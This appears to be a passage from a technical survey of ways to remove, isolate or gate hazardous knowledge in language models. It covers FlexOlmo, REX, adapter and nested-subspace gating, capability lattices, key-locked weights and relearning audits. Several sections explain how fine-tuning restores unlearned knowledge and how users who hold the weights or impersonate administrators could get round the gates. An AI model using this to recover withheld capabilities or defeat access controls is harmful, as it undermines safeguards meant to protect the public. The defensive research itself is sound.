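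The method starts with a public model of seven billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner makes a version with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model's MLP blocks. The owner trains one on private data and freezes the other, along with the attention blocks. Because all the owners train against the same frozen public expert, their experts remain compatible. In a test with four experts, the assembled model averaged 46.7 across several benchmarks, compared with 38.8 when the owners trained their experts without the frozen public one.

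A router normally has to train on everyone's data together, but here each owner trains only its own expert's row of the router. The row starts as the average of numerical summaries of 1,000 of the owner's documents, so it already matches similar text. The developer assembles the full model by combining the experts and stacking their rows, and can then adjust the router on public texts that resemble the private ones.

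Shi and colleagues used seven datasets to stand in for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The final model had 37 billion weights and ran four of its eight experts for each token. The table compares this model with the best rival method, which trains a separate model on each dataset and averages the predictions of the two most suitable models.

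| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code | Writing news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Separate models, averaged predictions | 47.6 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, but the averages in its tables rise by only 24% in this test and 30% in the one with four experts. Keeping the data separate also has a drawback. In the smaller test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 after router adjustment, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much.

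An operator can leave out a dataset by deleting its expert and router row. No other weights have trained on that data, so nothing the model learned from it remains. GRAM can't guarantee this, because its core also trains on the special texts. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. This is a weak test, because the expert had added less than five points to the public model's score of 76.0 at writing news. Removing the mathematics expert would have been more informative.

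The guarantee also covers data rather than abilities, because the model may learn the same subject from the public text or another owner's data. For instance, an expert trained on educational text raised the mathematics score from 8.2 to 13.6 by itself. A provider that wanted to withhold virology would have to filter it out of the public data and every other expert's data.

Post-training makes even the guarantee about data harder to keep. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the method to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that experts did much worse if the shared layers stayed frozen. So they let each expert's training change the shared layers, then averaged the resulting versions. Their five-expert model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 47.8 for an ordinary model whose post-training was repeated on all the data.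 But every expert's data affects the averaged layers, so deleting an expert no longer removes all of its data's influence.

### Copying the experts that hazardous text uses most

FlexOlmo's public model was never trained on the data that an operator may later want to exclude. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory in October 2026, addresses the harder case of a model that has already learned a hazardous subject. Its method is called REX, for "relocating into removable experts". The Shanghai team tested it separately for biosecurity and cybersecurity on three open models, Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 (which has the same number of layers and experts as Qwen3.5) and Gemma 4 (which has 30 layers of 128 experts). The hazardous text came from the collections published with WMDP, and the general text came from educational web pages.

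REX begins by adding eight new experts to every layer. For each original expert i, a program counts how often the router selects it for hazardous and for general text, and calculates the difference:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

Suppose one expert processes 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones, while another processes 12% and 2%. The second is more likely to hold something specific to the subject because its difference is larger, 10 points against 2. The program copies the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their router rows. It also scales down the originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7 to stop them competing with their copies. Setting the originals to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

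### Training the router to separate the two kinds of text

The model then trains on both kinds of text, with gradient masks like those SGTM uses in pretraining. The attention blocks, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen.

| Training text | New experts | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Available | New experts and router |
| General | Barred | Original experts and router |

The program bars the new experts by setting their scores to minus infinity before the router selects experts. Only the original experts then process general text, and the Shanghai team expects them to gradually lose hazardous knowledge that they are no longer trained on.

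"Relocating" describes what happens only loosely. In four of the six runs, including Qwen3.5 on biosecurity, the learning rate for the new experts was zero, so they remained copies of the originals with a little random noise added. Training changed only the router and the original experts.

When the model is in use, nobody tells it which text is hazardous, so the router has to learn to send hazardous text to the new experts unaided. Two extra losses train it to do this. The *mass loss* uses z, the new experts' average share of the weights gᵢ:

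on hazardous text: max(0, 0.75 − z)

on general text: max(0, z − 0.02)

If the new experts have 60% of the weight on hazardous text, the loss is 0.15, and it falls to zero once they reach 75%. (For Gemma 4, the target was 65%.) On general text, the loss is above zero when their share exceeds 2%.

A new expert can have a small weight and still take one of the eight places. The *rank loss* discourages this on general text:

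max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

Here s is the score of the original expert in eighth place, and h is the highest score among the new experts. If s is 1.50 and h is 1.45, the new expert just misses selection, but the loss is still 0.05. The loss is zero only when h is at least 0.1 below s.

On biosecurity text, the new experts' share of the weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, it reached only 35–47%, probably because the models trained on about seven million hazardous tokens, compared with about 160 million for biosecurity. The separation was also incomplete on general text, where the new experts in the biosecurity version of Intern-S2 still had about 20% of the weight, ten times the intended limit.

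### Deleting the new experts and cleaning up

The developer next deletes the new experts and their router rows. Much of the hazardous knowledge is still in the original experts and the frozen parts, so REX then applies RMU, the unlearning method published with WMDP, to the remaining experts in three early layers. The router stays frozen during this step. This prevents a shortcut described in *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which the router learns to avoid the experts that hold the knowledge but the knowledge stays in them.

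For post-training, the developer puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the whole model on ordinary instructions, and then deletes the new experts again for the public version. Authorised users get the version that still has them. The table shows both versions after the clean-up but before post-training.

| Model and subject | WMDP, original | WMDP, with new experts | WMDP, without them | MMLU, with | MMLU, without |
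|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biosecurity | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Intern-S2, biosecurity | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4, biosecurity | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 46.5% | 28.2% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 38.9% | 29.4% | 72.5% | 71.9% |

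Without the new experts, every model scores within nine points of chance. The authorised versions also lose some ability, with the largest loss in Intern-S2 on biosecurity. Post-training restores most of the lost ability, leaving them 2.3 to 6.0 points below the original models given the same fine-tuning.

MMLU scores changed little overall, but they fell more in subjects close to biosecurity. The ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but account for 57% to 75% of the total fall from the original models in the biosecurity runs. Qwen3.5 dropped from 86.9% to 66.9% on these subjects, but only from 81.7% to 79.0% on all others. Post-training brought its biology and health score back up to 72.8%. A student or doctor using the public version would probably notice the difference.

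In one run, on the cybersecurity version of Gemma 4, deleting the new experts also damaged an unrelated skill. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 63.1% to 53.6%, as large a drop as in the WMDP score. The public version's GSM8K score recovered to 69.9% after post-training, close to the original 71.4%.

### How much the deletion achieves

On Qwen3.5, the WMDP score is 48 points higher with the new experts than without them, which the Shanghai team takes as evidence that the experts hold the knowledge. But before the clean-up, deleting the experts lowered the score by only 19 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. On Gemma 4, deletion alone lowered the biosecurity score by 6 points and the cybersecurity score by 1.5.

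The gap probably widens after the clean-up because RMU has much less effect when the new experts are present. Hazardous tokens then go mainly to the new experts and bypass the original ones that RMU altered. Putting the new experts back would therefore restore both the knowledge they hold and access to knowledge that RMU had suppressed elsewhere in the model.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* includes versions that separate the two steps. The table gives their WMDP biosecurity scores. The last three rows show the same models after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

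| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Clean-up only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Deletion and clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Clean-up only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Deletion and clean-up, then fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Deletion and clean-up, then fine-tuned with the new experts back and deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

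Before fine-tuning, the clean-up accounts for most of the drop in the score. Adding deletion lowers the score by a further 4 to 15 points, but also reduces performance on biology and health. On Intern-S2, the score on those subjects was 85.8% after the clean-up alone and 68.2% after both steps. Deletion helps mainly after fine-tuning, which undoes most of the clean-up when RMU is used alone.

A control experiment confirms that it matters which experts are deleted. In the biosecurity version of Intern-S2, before the clean-up, the Shanghai team kept the new experts and deleted eight randomly chosen original experts from each layer. The WMDP score averaged 78.9% over five repetitions, almost the same as the 79.4% with nothing deleted. Deleting the new experts instead reduced it to 64.3%. MMLU was about 82% in both cases.

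The team ran this control on only one model, and it doesn't show that the extra training was necessary. A test of that would delete the eight original experts that biosecurity text uses most, without any copying or training, but the paper doesn't report one.

The paper compares versions of the training on Intern-S2. The score after deletion was 64.3% with the full method, 70.2% without the two routing losses, 65.9% without barring the new experts on general text, and 68.4% with the gradient masks alone. Barring the new experts therefore helped only when combined with the routing losses. These differences of a few points come from one training run per version, so they are only rough evidence for the value of each part.

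### What survives fine-tuning

The Shanghai team emphasises that REX holds up under further training. Over the 250 million tokens, the biosecurity score of the public version of Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The score of a version treated with standard RMU, using settings chosen separately from those of the clean-up, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. On Gemma 4, REX ended at 41.3% and RMU at 60.8%. REX did worst on Intern-S2, where the score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, about half as far above chance as the original model's score.

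In cybersecurity, the public versions ended between 27.3% and 34.0%. In all six runs, REX had a lower final score than every unlearning method that hadn't ruined the model. The smallest gap was on Gemma 4 in cybersecurity, where REX ended at 34.0% and an unlearning method called PDU ended at 35.5%.

These comparisons favour REX because the developer restored its models' new experts for fine-tuning. The router could send any hazardous text to those experts, and the resulting changes disappeared when the developer deleted the experts again. The models treated with RMU had no comparable removable component to store relearned knowledge. This is an advantage for a developer doing its own post-training, but it doesn't help once the public model has been released, since outsiders don't have the deleted experts.

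The fifth row of the table is closer to what an outsider would do. When fine-tuned without the new experts, Qwen3.5 rose to 63.0% and Intern-S2 to 64.6%, almost the same as their scores after deletion alone (62.9% and 64.3%). For these two models, ordinary fine-tuning seems to have reversed the clean-up but not the effect of the deletion. Gemma 4 kept more of the benefit, ending at 55.7%.

Deletion therefore has a lasting effect, but a smaller one than it appears from the headline figures. The best unlearning methods ended at 76.0% on Qwen3.5, 75.6% on Intern-S2 and 60.8% on Gemma 4. REX leads them by 20 to 33 points if the developer puts the experts back for fine-tuning, and by 5 to 13 points otherwise. REX has no real lead in the cybersecurity version of Gemma 4, where it is at 35.7% and PDU is at 35.5%.

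A developer that keeps its weights private could also finish post-training first and apply RMU last, as Li and colleagues recommended. The Shanghai team applied every unlearning method before fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether REX would beat RMU in that order. REX would still have the advantage of producing the authorised and public versions from one fine-tuning run.

The fine-tuning was also a mild test, because the Shanghai team had removed the life-science material from the instructions. The biosecurity scores rose even without it. Someone adapting a public model for medical work would train it on the kind of material that was removed, and an attacker could train it on virology papers.

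The paper reports no relearning test like those Shilov et al. and Roland et al. ran on models that had modules since pretraining. Separating the knowledge is harder with REX because the remaining weights learned the subject before anyone tried to separate it. After deletion alone, the model still scores more than 60% on WMDP's biosecurity questions.

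## Gating parts of the weights for different users

REX gives a provider two versions of a model, one for approved users and one for everyone else. A provider with many kinds of customers may want finer control from a single set of weights. It can add a few weights for one customer's requests, or withhold some of the existing weights from another's, while running both on the same machine.

### Attaching an adapter to a request

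A low-rank adapter stores a change to a weight matrix in compressed form. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the trained matrix W alone and added the product of two thin matrices:

h = Wx + BAx

Here x is the input and h is the output. A turns x into a short list of r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and B turns that list into a full-length output. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect.

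In GPT-3, a square attention matrix with 12,288 rows has 151 million weights, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. When Hu and colleagues adapted two such matrices in every layer, the adapters took up 35 megabytes in total, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. Storing one copy of the model with a hundred sets of adapters would therefore take about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take 35,000.

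The fastest way to run a single adapter is to add BA to W in advance. The merged matrix is the same size as W, so answers take no longer, and the operator can later subtract BA and add a different adapter. But every request then gets the same adapter. Providers batch requests to use their hardware efficiently, and users with different adapters can't share a merged matrix.

To serve requests with different adapters in the same batch, the program keeps W and the adapters separate. It computes Wx for the whole batch in one operation and then BAx for each request. To detach an adapter from a request, the program skips that request's BAx. As *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out, the adapter part can't be folded into the one large multiplication, so the program has to handle many small multiplications efficiently.

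*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for serving many adapters with one model. It keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the graphics processor (GPU) only those that the current batch needs. It also uses the queue to start loading adapters for the next batch early. On one GPU, a Llama model with seven billion weights handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. An alternative set-up that kept a merged copy of the model for each adapter ran out of memory at 100 adapters.

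A model normally caches the attention blocks' intermediate results for a text, and requests that begin with the same text can share them. An adapter changes those results. According to *ForkKV* (2026), the program then has to compute and store a separate cache for each adapter, which slows down groups of agents that share long instructions but use different adapters.

Detaching an adapter leaves the underlying model's knowledge intact, so it can control access to a subject only if that model lacks knowledge of it. Roland and colleagues used filtered models of this kind when they compared adapters with GRAM. To withhold knowledge already in a model's original weights, the operator has to restrict those weights.

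### Keeping only the first pieces of a matrix

Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models*, developed a way to do this, although their aim was to save computation. They replaced W with a product BA and let the operator use only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A. Each column and row together make one piece of the matrix:

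W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Suppose a matrix is the sum of two pieces, the first with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the second with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The full matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). With both pieces in use (g = 2), the input (1, 0) gives the output (3, 1), and the input (0, 1) gives (1, 3). With only the first piece (g = 1), both inputs give (2, 2), so the rest of the model can't use this matrix to tell them apart. The two output numbers are always equal at g = 1, and the matrix can produce those same outputs and others at g = 2. The method is called nested because the possible outputs at each level include all those at the level below.

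Cutting pieces off an ordinary trained model ruins it, because training relied on having all of them. Rauba and van der Schaar therefore trained at two levels in every step, the highest and a randomly chosen lower one, and minimised

e^(−s₁)L₁ + s₁ + e^(−s₂)L₂ + s₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses at the two levels and s₁ and s₂ are numbers the model learns. For any loss L, the best value of s makes the weight e^(−s) equal to 1/L. A level with a loss of 4 then gets half the weight of a level with a loss of 2, which keeps the weakest versions of the model from dominating training. One model trained this way could run with half the arithmetic and lose only five percentage points of accuracy. At high levels there is no saving, because two multiplications replace one. For a square matrix, g has to be below half the number of rows before the arithmetic falls.

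### Giving each request as little as it needs

Under the principle of least privilege in computer security, each program or user gets only the access it needs. Rauba and colleagues applied this principle to language models by treating g as the level of access. In their design, a monitor gathers information about a request, an allocator chooses g, and an enforcer applies that level inside the model.

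They tested several allocators on simple puzzles, such as deciding whether a long string of letters contains a shorter one. On this puzzle, Pythia-1B, a model with one billion weights, was almost always right at the top level of 2,048 and scored 76% at the lowest level of 128. An allocator that started at the lowest level and moved up whenever the model was unsure scored 89% with an average level of 291. An allocator that chose one fixed level for all questions scored 92% but needed an average level of 597. (These figures are averages over three accuracy targets.)

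This reduces how much of the model an average request uses, but it doesn't control who can use which capabilities. A hard question about growing a pathogen would make the model uncertain, so the allocator would give it more capability. To prevent this, an operator needs to limit the capability available to each user. Rauba and colleagues' design allows for such limits, but the allocators they tested received only the prompt.

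Another experiment came closer to withholding a subject. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, lowering most matrices one at a time had little effect, but lowering a few of them affected some subjects much more than others. The researchers searched for combinations of up to nine lowered matrices and found some that reduced scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while largely sparing other subjects. They call the evidence that this is feasible "overwhelming", but in describing the search they don't mention checking the chosen combinations on separate questions.

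Another experiment tested whether low levels remove an ability or only hide it. Pythia-1B was told to write a poem about the moon instead of answering a puzzle about matching brackets. At levels of 512 and above, a probe could still read the right answer from the hidden state. At 64 and below, the probe did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that a low enough level removes the ability, but it comes from one puzzle and from lowering the level of the whole model.

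### Combining restrictions and pooling answers

Vanagas and colleagues, including one researcher from the least-privilege paper, extended the idea to many users with different permissions. They call each user, endpoint or access key a *principal*. A setting specifies a level for each gated matrix, and a gateway assigns a setting to each principal. They call this capability-gated deployment.

Suppose a model has two gates, each with levels from 1 to 10. The setting (4, 10) restricts biology, and (10, 3) restricts cybersecurity. A user subject to both restrictions gets the lower level at each gate, (4, 3), which is called the *meet* of the two settings. The *join* takes the higher level at each gate, here (10, 10), which is the full model. Neither (4, 10) nor (10, 3) ranks above the other, because each is higher at one gate. But any two settings have a meet and a join, which makes the set of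 settings a lattice.

The join matters when users pool their answers, because together they do at least as well on every subject as the better account. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require the join of a group's settings to lack any subject that every member should lack. The test is cautious because the join may answer a question that needs both gates open, which neither account could answer alone. If a provider restricts biology through the first gate for one user and through the second for another, the join is again (10, 10) and the test fails. The provider can avoid this by using the same gate for both users. For example, the join of (4, 10) and (4, 3) is (4, 10), which keeps the biology restriction.

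### What the proof assumes

Vanagas and colleagues prove that adding a second restriction can't undo the first, assuming that lowering a gate never raises accuracy on a withheld subject. Since the meet of the two settings is at least as low as either one at every gate, its accuracy on a withheld subject can't be higher than either's. The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption, so it would be useful to know how often it fails.

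The other half of the theory concerns skills the user is supposed to keep. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when it scores the right option above all the others, and the margin is the gap between the right option's score and the highest score among the wrong ones. In this invented example, closing either gate lowers the margin on a law question by 0.6. On a biology question, closing the first gate lowers the margin by 0.8, but closing the second raises it by 0.4.

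| Setting | Margin on the law question | Margin on the biology question |
|---|---|---|
| Full model (10, 10) | 1.0, right | 0.5, right |
| Biology restricted (4, 10) | 0.4, right | −0.3, wrong |
| Cybersecurity restricted (10, 3) | 0.4, right | 0.9, right |
| Both restricted (4, 3) | −0.2, wrong | 0.1, right |

The model still answers the law question correctly under either restriction alone, but it gets the question wrong under both. If every law question had these margins, accuracy would fall from 100% to zero under both restrictions, despite no drop under either one alone. Therefore, no formula based only on the two separate losses can guarantee anything useful about the combined loss. The only way to determine the combined loss is to test both restrictions together.

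The assumption behind the proof fails in the biology column. The second restriction raises the margin enough to restore an answer that the first removed.

The assumption sometimes fails in practice. Vanagas and colleagues lowered gates one at a time and measured accuracy on groups of questions. Accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 percentage points. The proof allows for small failures. If combining two restrictions restores at most two points of accuracy, the restriction weakens by at most two points. On held-out questions, no combination restored more than 2.4 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

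### Searching for settings in Qwen3-1.7B

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights. Each of its 28 layers has three MLP matrices, and each matrix has one gate, for a total of 84. Each gate has ten levels, so there are 10⁸⁴ possible settings. The researchers first trained the model to tolerate lowered levels. This training included random settings that lowered only one to three gates, because the settings they planned to use would lower just a few. The training took 23 hours on one GPU, and the whole experiment took about 45.

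They then looked for one setting that restricted biosecurity, one for chemistry and one for cybersecurity, using the WMDP questions. Lowering a gate deletes the last entries of the list Ax, so a single forward and backward pass through the model can estimate what each entry adds to the margin. Adding up the estimates for the deleted entries predicts the effect of every level at once. These predictions were good at ranking changes but underestimated large ones, so the researchers used them only to help choose which gates to measure. The search then built up combinations of the most promising gates and scored each one roughly as

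score = R − 2S − 100E − F

R is the average accuracy on subjects to keep, and S is the average accuracy on subjects to withhold. E is the loss of accuracy on kept subjects beyond a tolerance of one percentage point, and F is the estimated damage to fluency. Each point lost beyond the tolerance lowers the score as much as a 50-point cut in accuracy on hazardous subjects raises it, so the search strongly favours protecting the kept subjects. The score treats any hazardous accuracy below 25% as 25%. A model that does worse than chance must still contain the information needed to identify the right answers and avoid them, so rewarding such low accuracy would favour hiding knowledge over removing it.

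The researchers also required that a setting raise perplexity on ordinary text by no more than 10%. No cybersecurity setting met this limit, so they used the one that came closest, at 12%.

The predictions mattered less than the measurements. For chemistry, the search found the same setting without the predictions and needed fewer evaluations. Even when the researchers started it from the gates that looked least specific to chemistry, the search still reduced the chemistry score by 7.4 points.

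### What held-out questions showed

Before measuring anything, Vanagas and colleagues split each set of questions in half. They searched for settings using one half and looked at the other only once, after choosing the settings. On the search half, the three settings lowered scores in their own subjects by 7.5 points for biology, 16.0 for chemistry and 3.4 for cybersecurity. On the held-out half, the biology score fell by 3.8 points and the chemistry score by 5.3, but the cybersecurity score rose by 1.0.

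The table shows how many percentage points the held-out scores fell under each setting, so negative numbers are gains. The nearby subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science, and the distant ones are philosophy, US history, international law and macroeconomics.

| What the setting restricts | Biology (WMDP) | Chemistry (WMDP) | Cybersecurity (WMDP) | Nearby subjects | Distant subjects | Rise in perplexity |
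|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 10% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 12% |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 18% |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 37% |

On new questions, there is little sign that the settings were specific to their subjects. All three single settings, including the one meant for cybersecurity, lowered performance in biology by about the same amount, and their effects on chemistry were also similar. The biology setting lowered performance in philosophy, history, law and economics nearly as much as in biology.

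The reductions were also small. With biology restricted, the model still answered about 61% of the held-out biology questions correctly, compared with 65% for the full model. Vanagas and colleagues define a subject as withheld when accuracy is close to chance, and none of these settings meets that definition. Their finding that "security composes" therefore means that combining weak restrictions usually didn't make them weaker. In 145 of 180 comparisons on held-out questions, a combined setting lowered accuracy on a restricted subject by at least as much as the original setting did.

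The damage to kept skills is clearer in a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Each of its three settings, applied alone, changed the score on distant subjects by at most 1.6 points, but applying all three together lowered it by about 17 points. The settings already broke the fluency limit when applied alone, so a careful provider would have rejected them. In Qwen3, the biology and chemistry settings each met the limit, but combining them raised perplexity by 18%.

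Probes suggested that the small amount of biology knowledge that disappeared from Qwen3's answers had mostly disappeared from its hidden states too. The probes still detected plenty of hazardous knowledge there, as expected, since the model answers most of the questions correctly.

### Choosing and testing settings on separate questions

The search made the settings look better than they were because it compared many candidates on the same questions. Each score is partly luck, and the candidate with the best score has usually been lucky. Small tests make this worse. WMDP has only 408 chemistry questions, so each half had about 204, and one question was worth half a point. Chemistry also had the largest drop between the two halves, from 16.0 points to 5.3. Vanagas and colleagues tried to guard against luck by recalculating each finalist's score on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and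 choosing the setting with the best lower-quartile score. This didn't solve the problem because all the resamples came from the same half.

The side effects also looked better on the search half, where all three settings appeared to *improve* the nearby subjects. A method the researchers had proposed for detecting hidden knowledge looked better there too. They expected restrictions that only hid knowledge to weaken when combined with others. The correlation was 0.88 and highly significant on the search half, but −0.39 and not significant on the held-out half, and they reported that the method had failed.

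A provider should therefore set aside test questions before the search begins and use them only after fixing the settings. The test needs to cover the combinations that real users will have and those that cooperating accounts might form together. If a setting fails, the provider needs fresh questions for the next attempt, because repeatedly checking against the same held-out set makes it part of the search. The same caution applies to the earlier results on suppressing chemistry in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

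### Running the switches safely

A gate inside the model has no way to identify who sent a request, so the provider has to build that check around it. In Huang and Singh's design, private experts run only for authorised users. A trusted service checks the user's identity and looks up the permission, which nothing written in the prompt can change. Their program grants access only if the permission is the logical value "true", and denies it if the value is missing, misspelled or sent as text. They tested 64 scenarios, including prompts that impersonated an administrator and batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised requests. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases that should have been denied.

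A user's default access depends on the kind of gate. If an adapter that adds a skill fails to load, the user doesn't get the skill. With nested gates, the highest setting is the full model, so a program that runs the weights without a setting gives the user the full model. The operator therefore has to make a restricted setting the default and refuse the request if the program can't apply that setting.

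The cache needs the same protection. If an approved user's request stores a private expert's results in a cache, reusing that cache for another user could expose part of the restricted computation. Huang and Singh label each cache with the permission and model version that produced it, and their program rejects a mismatch before the model runs. Separate caches slow down adapter serving, but here they are also necessary for security.

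Huang and Singh check which weights ran by logging the layer, the token, the group of experts selected and the access decision, then comparing the log with independent counters attached to the experts. They warn that such logs can reveal sensitive details of the access policy, so the provider has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

The provider must also control who can change the switches or the weights behind them. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a user selects an adapter by putting its name in the request's "model" field. A provider that uses adapters for access control must therefore check that the user is allowed to use the named adapter. vLLM can also load new adapters while running, but its documentation warns against using this feature in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. An earlier version of the documentation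 explains that users may be able to take part in managing the adapters. Huang and Singh's procedure verifies the identity of the model and the private weights before it accepts a request.

These measures do not stop an approved user from sharing an answer with somebody else, and search tools or laboratory software connected to the model need their own permission checks. Huang and Singh did not study whether response times or memory use could reveal which experts had run. Rauba and colleagues warn that providers could use the same gates for hidden censorship or unfair tiers of access, and Huang and Singh recommend a transparent way for users to appeal.

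### When users hold the weights

Vanagas and colleagues assume that users can only query the model, not alter its weights. They measure average accuracy on a fixed set of questions, which leaves open how well the gates would resist such a user who keeps adapting prompts to get past them. Someone who has the weights can raise every gate to its highest level, because a lower setting leaves the unused pieces in the file.

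*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of switch for models whose weights are public. The released model works normally without a key. A secret key lists pairs of attention heads and MLP neurons to swap between layers, which moves about 5% of the weights. Authorised users apply the key to give the model extra abilities.

The developer has to train both arrangements together from the start, because swapping weights in a finished model destroys what it has learned. The developer then fine-tunes the secret arrangement on private data, updating only the swappable weights and penalising changes to the public model's behaviour. A model with 180 million weights, trained this way on the details of 400 invented people, recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Training the secret arrangement on only one step in twenty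 limited the extra pretraining compute to about 5%.

The experiments used small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The method also depends on keeping the key secret after the weights are public. A provider can withdraw a user's access to a model it hosts, but it can't recall a leaked key from people who already have the weights.

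## Testing whether a handle still works after further training

Developers keep training a model after they install a handle, and anyone who obtains the weights can train it again. Either kind of training can restore a capability that seemed to be gone. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) measures how much further training recovers after unlearning, and its method also suits built-in handles.

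### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

Suppose an unlearning procedure is used to make a model forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Deeb and Roger count the fact as removed only if the resulting weights would be the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the true answer been 1949. Formally, this condition is I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information also used in the leakage scores.

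Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an experiment. They choose unlearned facts that don't help in guessing one another and split them at random into a training set T and a test set V. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V. Since T doesn't contain the answers to V, a higher score on V means that the fine-tuning uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights.

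They tested this on Llama 3, with eight billion weights, using 628 facts for T and 157 for V, drawn from WMDP, MMLU and a list of dated events. RMU and two other unlearning methods had lowered the model's accuracy on these facts. After fine-tuning on T, accuracy on V returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. Because guessing scores 25%, recovering 88% of the accuracy means recovering a smaller share of the knowledge. For example, if the original model scores 60%, a model that recovers from 25% to 53% has regained 80% of the lost accuracy. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the model recovered most of the dates after fine-tuning.

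Other researchers, including Łucki and colleagues (2025), report similar reversals. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that attacks on the weights often restored accuracy to near the original model's. One of these attacks fine-tuned the model on just five samples.

Deeb and Roger got a different result for invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. For two of the three methods, less than 35% of the accuracy returned. A developer who tests a handle only on facts added late in training may therefore overestimate how well it will keep working after further training.

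### A procedure for an auditor

1. State what the other party can do: send queries, fine-tune through the provider's service, or change the weights directly. Test the version of the model that this party would receive.
2. Collect comparison models: the full model, one that never trained on the subject, and a copy of the full model with a random part of equal size removed.
3. Try the fine-tuning attack on a model known to be hiding knowledge, to confirm that it can find some.
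4. Run a relearning test at several budgets. Try several learning rates at each budget and keep the strongest result.
5. Score the models on questions that nobody used to build or tune the handle, in more than one format.
6. Measure neighbouring subjects and general ability alongside the missing subject.
7. Repeat the tests after every round of post-training.

The result depends on what data the attacker has. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on different mixtures of data. Some looked robust when fine-tuned only on harmless text, but recovered most of what they had unlearned when the mixture also included some of the removed examples.

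Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a model does not strictly need to resist fine-tuning to be safe from someone who can only query it. They still recommend testing for this resistance because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure directly. For example, probes had found little hazardous knowledge in models treated with RMU, but people later extracted such knowledge with handwritten prompts.

### Choosing comparison models

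A relearning result means little without a comparison model, and Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with measuring relearning time.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a memorised secret out of a small model, and two tests of the edit gave very different results. When they trained the edited model on the secret itself, the secret returned within one to three steps, depending on which weights they had edited. When they trained it on background text that didn't contain the secret, the probability it gave the secret stayed below 0.3% throughout 50 steps, as low as in a model that had never seen it. The first test can't show whether training uncovered the secret or taught it again. The second suggests that the secret is gone, but a probe could still read it perfectly from the edited model's hidden states.

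*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a model trained without the subject as the target for its relearning curves. Training such a model may be too expensive at commercial scale, so an auditor may have to use a smaller pair of models or test facts that no model could know. Deeb and Roger tested invented birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, which is close to guessing, so T revealed little about V.

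Random removal instead tests whether the choice of part mattered. It did for REX's experts, but apparently not for the Steerling-8B concepts chosen in the triage test.

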